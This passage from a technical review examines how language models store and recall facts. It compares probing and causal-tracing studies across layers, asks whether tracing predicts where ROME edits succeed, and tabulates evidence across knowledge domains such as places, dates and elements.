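The person's name made little difference. Liu and colleagues first used invented names that didn't occur in the large text collections they searched. When they replaced these in the English scenes with common names from the five languages, each model's accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point. But the questions in the scenes are also worded differently from the direct prompts. Wording mattered a lot in the experiment with false statements, so some of the drop may come from the new wording rather than the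 indirect reference.

Which relations are easy or hard differs across these studies. Capitals fit the linear map well and models usually recall them, but results for capitals are also among those that worsen most when a scene mentions the country indirectly. A result for capitals may therefore not hold for another relation, or even for capitals under another test.

### Which layer holds the fact?

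Researchers often summarise their results by naming the layers where a model represents a fact. The answers seem to conflict:

| Study | Facts and model | Where they looked | What they measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sports, Pythia 2.8B | End of the name | Whether a linear classifier can read the sport | By layer 6 of 32 |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Sports, GPT-J | End of the name | Whether a linear map gives the model's answer | 7 to 17 of 28 |
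| Meng and colleagues | Mixed facts, GPT-2 XL | End of the name | Whether restoring an activation restores the answer | Peak at 15 of 48 |
| Lei and Cooper | Elements, Llama models | End of the prompt | Whether a probe can read a property | Middle layers |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Capitals, 31 models | End of the prompt | When the output step favours the true or false answer | Second half |

The studies use different models, look at different tokens and measure different things, so their results don't show that models recall sports early, elements later and capitals last. A probe can detect information long before the model is ready to output it, as Lei and Cooper found for the elements. Applying the output step to an early activation shows only whether that activation already resembles the one that produces the answer. Restoring an activation tests whether it affects the answer.

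The words that follow the name in the prompt also matter. In GPT-J, the linear map for sports stopped working after layer 17 when the prompt continued with "plays the sport of". When Hernandez and colleagues removed those words, so that the sport came right after the name, the map kept working in later layers. They suggest that the later layers replace information about the athlete with information for predicting the next word. Researchers would have to use the same model, token position and measurement for all kinds of facts to find out whether different kinds appear at different depths.

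### How causal tracing locates a fact

Causal tracing is the best-known method for locating facts. Meng and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL with sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. Run the model normally and save all of its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" should fall.
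3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the one saved in step 1.
4. Record how much of the lost probability returns, then repeat for every token and layer.

The effect of an activation is

effect = P(answer, with the activation restored) − P(answer, with noise only)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, but the model is about to output the answer there.

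Meng and colleagues then restored activations while keeping the feed-forward outputs for the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then had almost no effect. This suggests that the middle feed-forward layers are needed after the model has processed the name. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers look up the subject's properties and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. The Google DeepMind team found a similar two-step process for athletes, although the lookup in Pythia came earlier.

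An average over 1,000 facts can hide large differences between individual ones. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two wordings for the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples from a software demonstration, but they suggest that researchers should trace a fact with several wordings before assigning it to a layer.

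### Does tracing show where to edit?

If a fact is stored in the layer that tracing identifies, editing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, comparing each fact's tracing result with the success of ROME edits at different layers.

ROME normally edits layer 6 in GPT-J. Edits at that layer were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

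The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer, and there was little left for tracing to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

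An edit can work far from where tracing locates a fact because each layer adds its output to a running total, and a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Benz and colleagues give Elon Musk's birthplace as an example. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, a word related to South Africa first appeared among the output step's ten most likely tokens at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24, so the new fact didn't emerge in the same way as the old one.

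Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, further strengthen the case against using edits as evidence of location. They studied truthful answering in Alpaca 7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to select 16 heads, and a simple edit worked much better on these than on randomly chosen ones. But when they trained the edits to work as well as possible, editing 16 random heads was often just as effective. Editing a single head was also as effective for 5 of the 24 heads they tried. The lead of the selected heads had come from the way the researchers chose the original edit. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour rather than a single fact, but a flexible edit could create the same problem in studies of factual recall.

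Tracing predicts good places to edit in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one model, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effects had declined. These results compare whole layers, so even the high correlation doesn't show that tracing can find the best layer for an individual fact.

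Causal tracing is still useful. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* concludes that tracing shows which activations carry the information during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Tracing also correctly identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### The domains compared

The evidence from each domain depends partly on what researchers can control there.

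| Domain | Number of entities | Kind of order | What researchers can control | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | About 40,000 worldwide | Map | Which countries or continents to hold out | Probes locate new places much better than spelling alone allows | Country labels explain much of the success, and probes fail on new continents |
| Birth and death years | About 37,500 historical figures | Line | Which period to hold out; how far to shift a year | Shifting activations along one direction changes birth years fairly steadily | The same shifts change other answers |
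| Weekdays and months | 7 and 12 | Cycle | The starting day or month and the interval to add | Moving a weekday to another point on the ring changes the answer as predicted | Too few entities for strong held-out tests |
| Chemical elements | 50 | Line and table | Which element to leave out; the candidate shape | Adding the correct group angles improves reconstructed answers, while shuffled angles make them worse | Plain numbers fit the same spiral fairly well |
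| Nested categories | 593 noun categories in the main test | Tree | The level of the tree; which words to hold out | Swapping category directions usually changes answers about organisms in Llama models | The swaps often fail in Qwen models, and word counts reproduce much of the geometry |
| Attributes of cities | 3,552 | Related attributes | Which attribute to change and which to keep | Trained interventions can change a city's country and usually keep its other attributes | Training can exaggerate the effect of an intervention |
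| Athletes' sports | 1,500 | None | The set of possible answers | A classifier built from the model's own weights can replace the extraction step | Names give hints, and the lookup remains unexplained |
| Invented people | Up to 100,000 in the main experiment | None | The wording, order and number of texts about each person | Varying the biographies raises correct answers from 9.7% to 96.6% | Small models and artificial text |
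| Mixed relations | More than 10,000 facts in 47 relations | Mostly none | The relation, with the model and method kept the same | One linear map per relation often reproduces the model's answers | Some lists are very short, and scoring uses only the first token |
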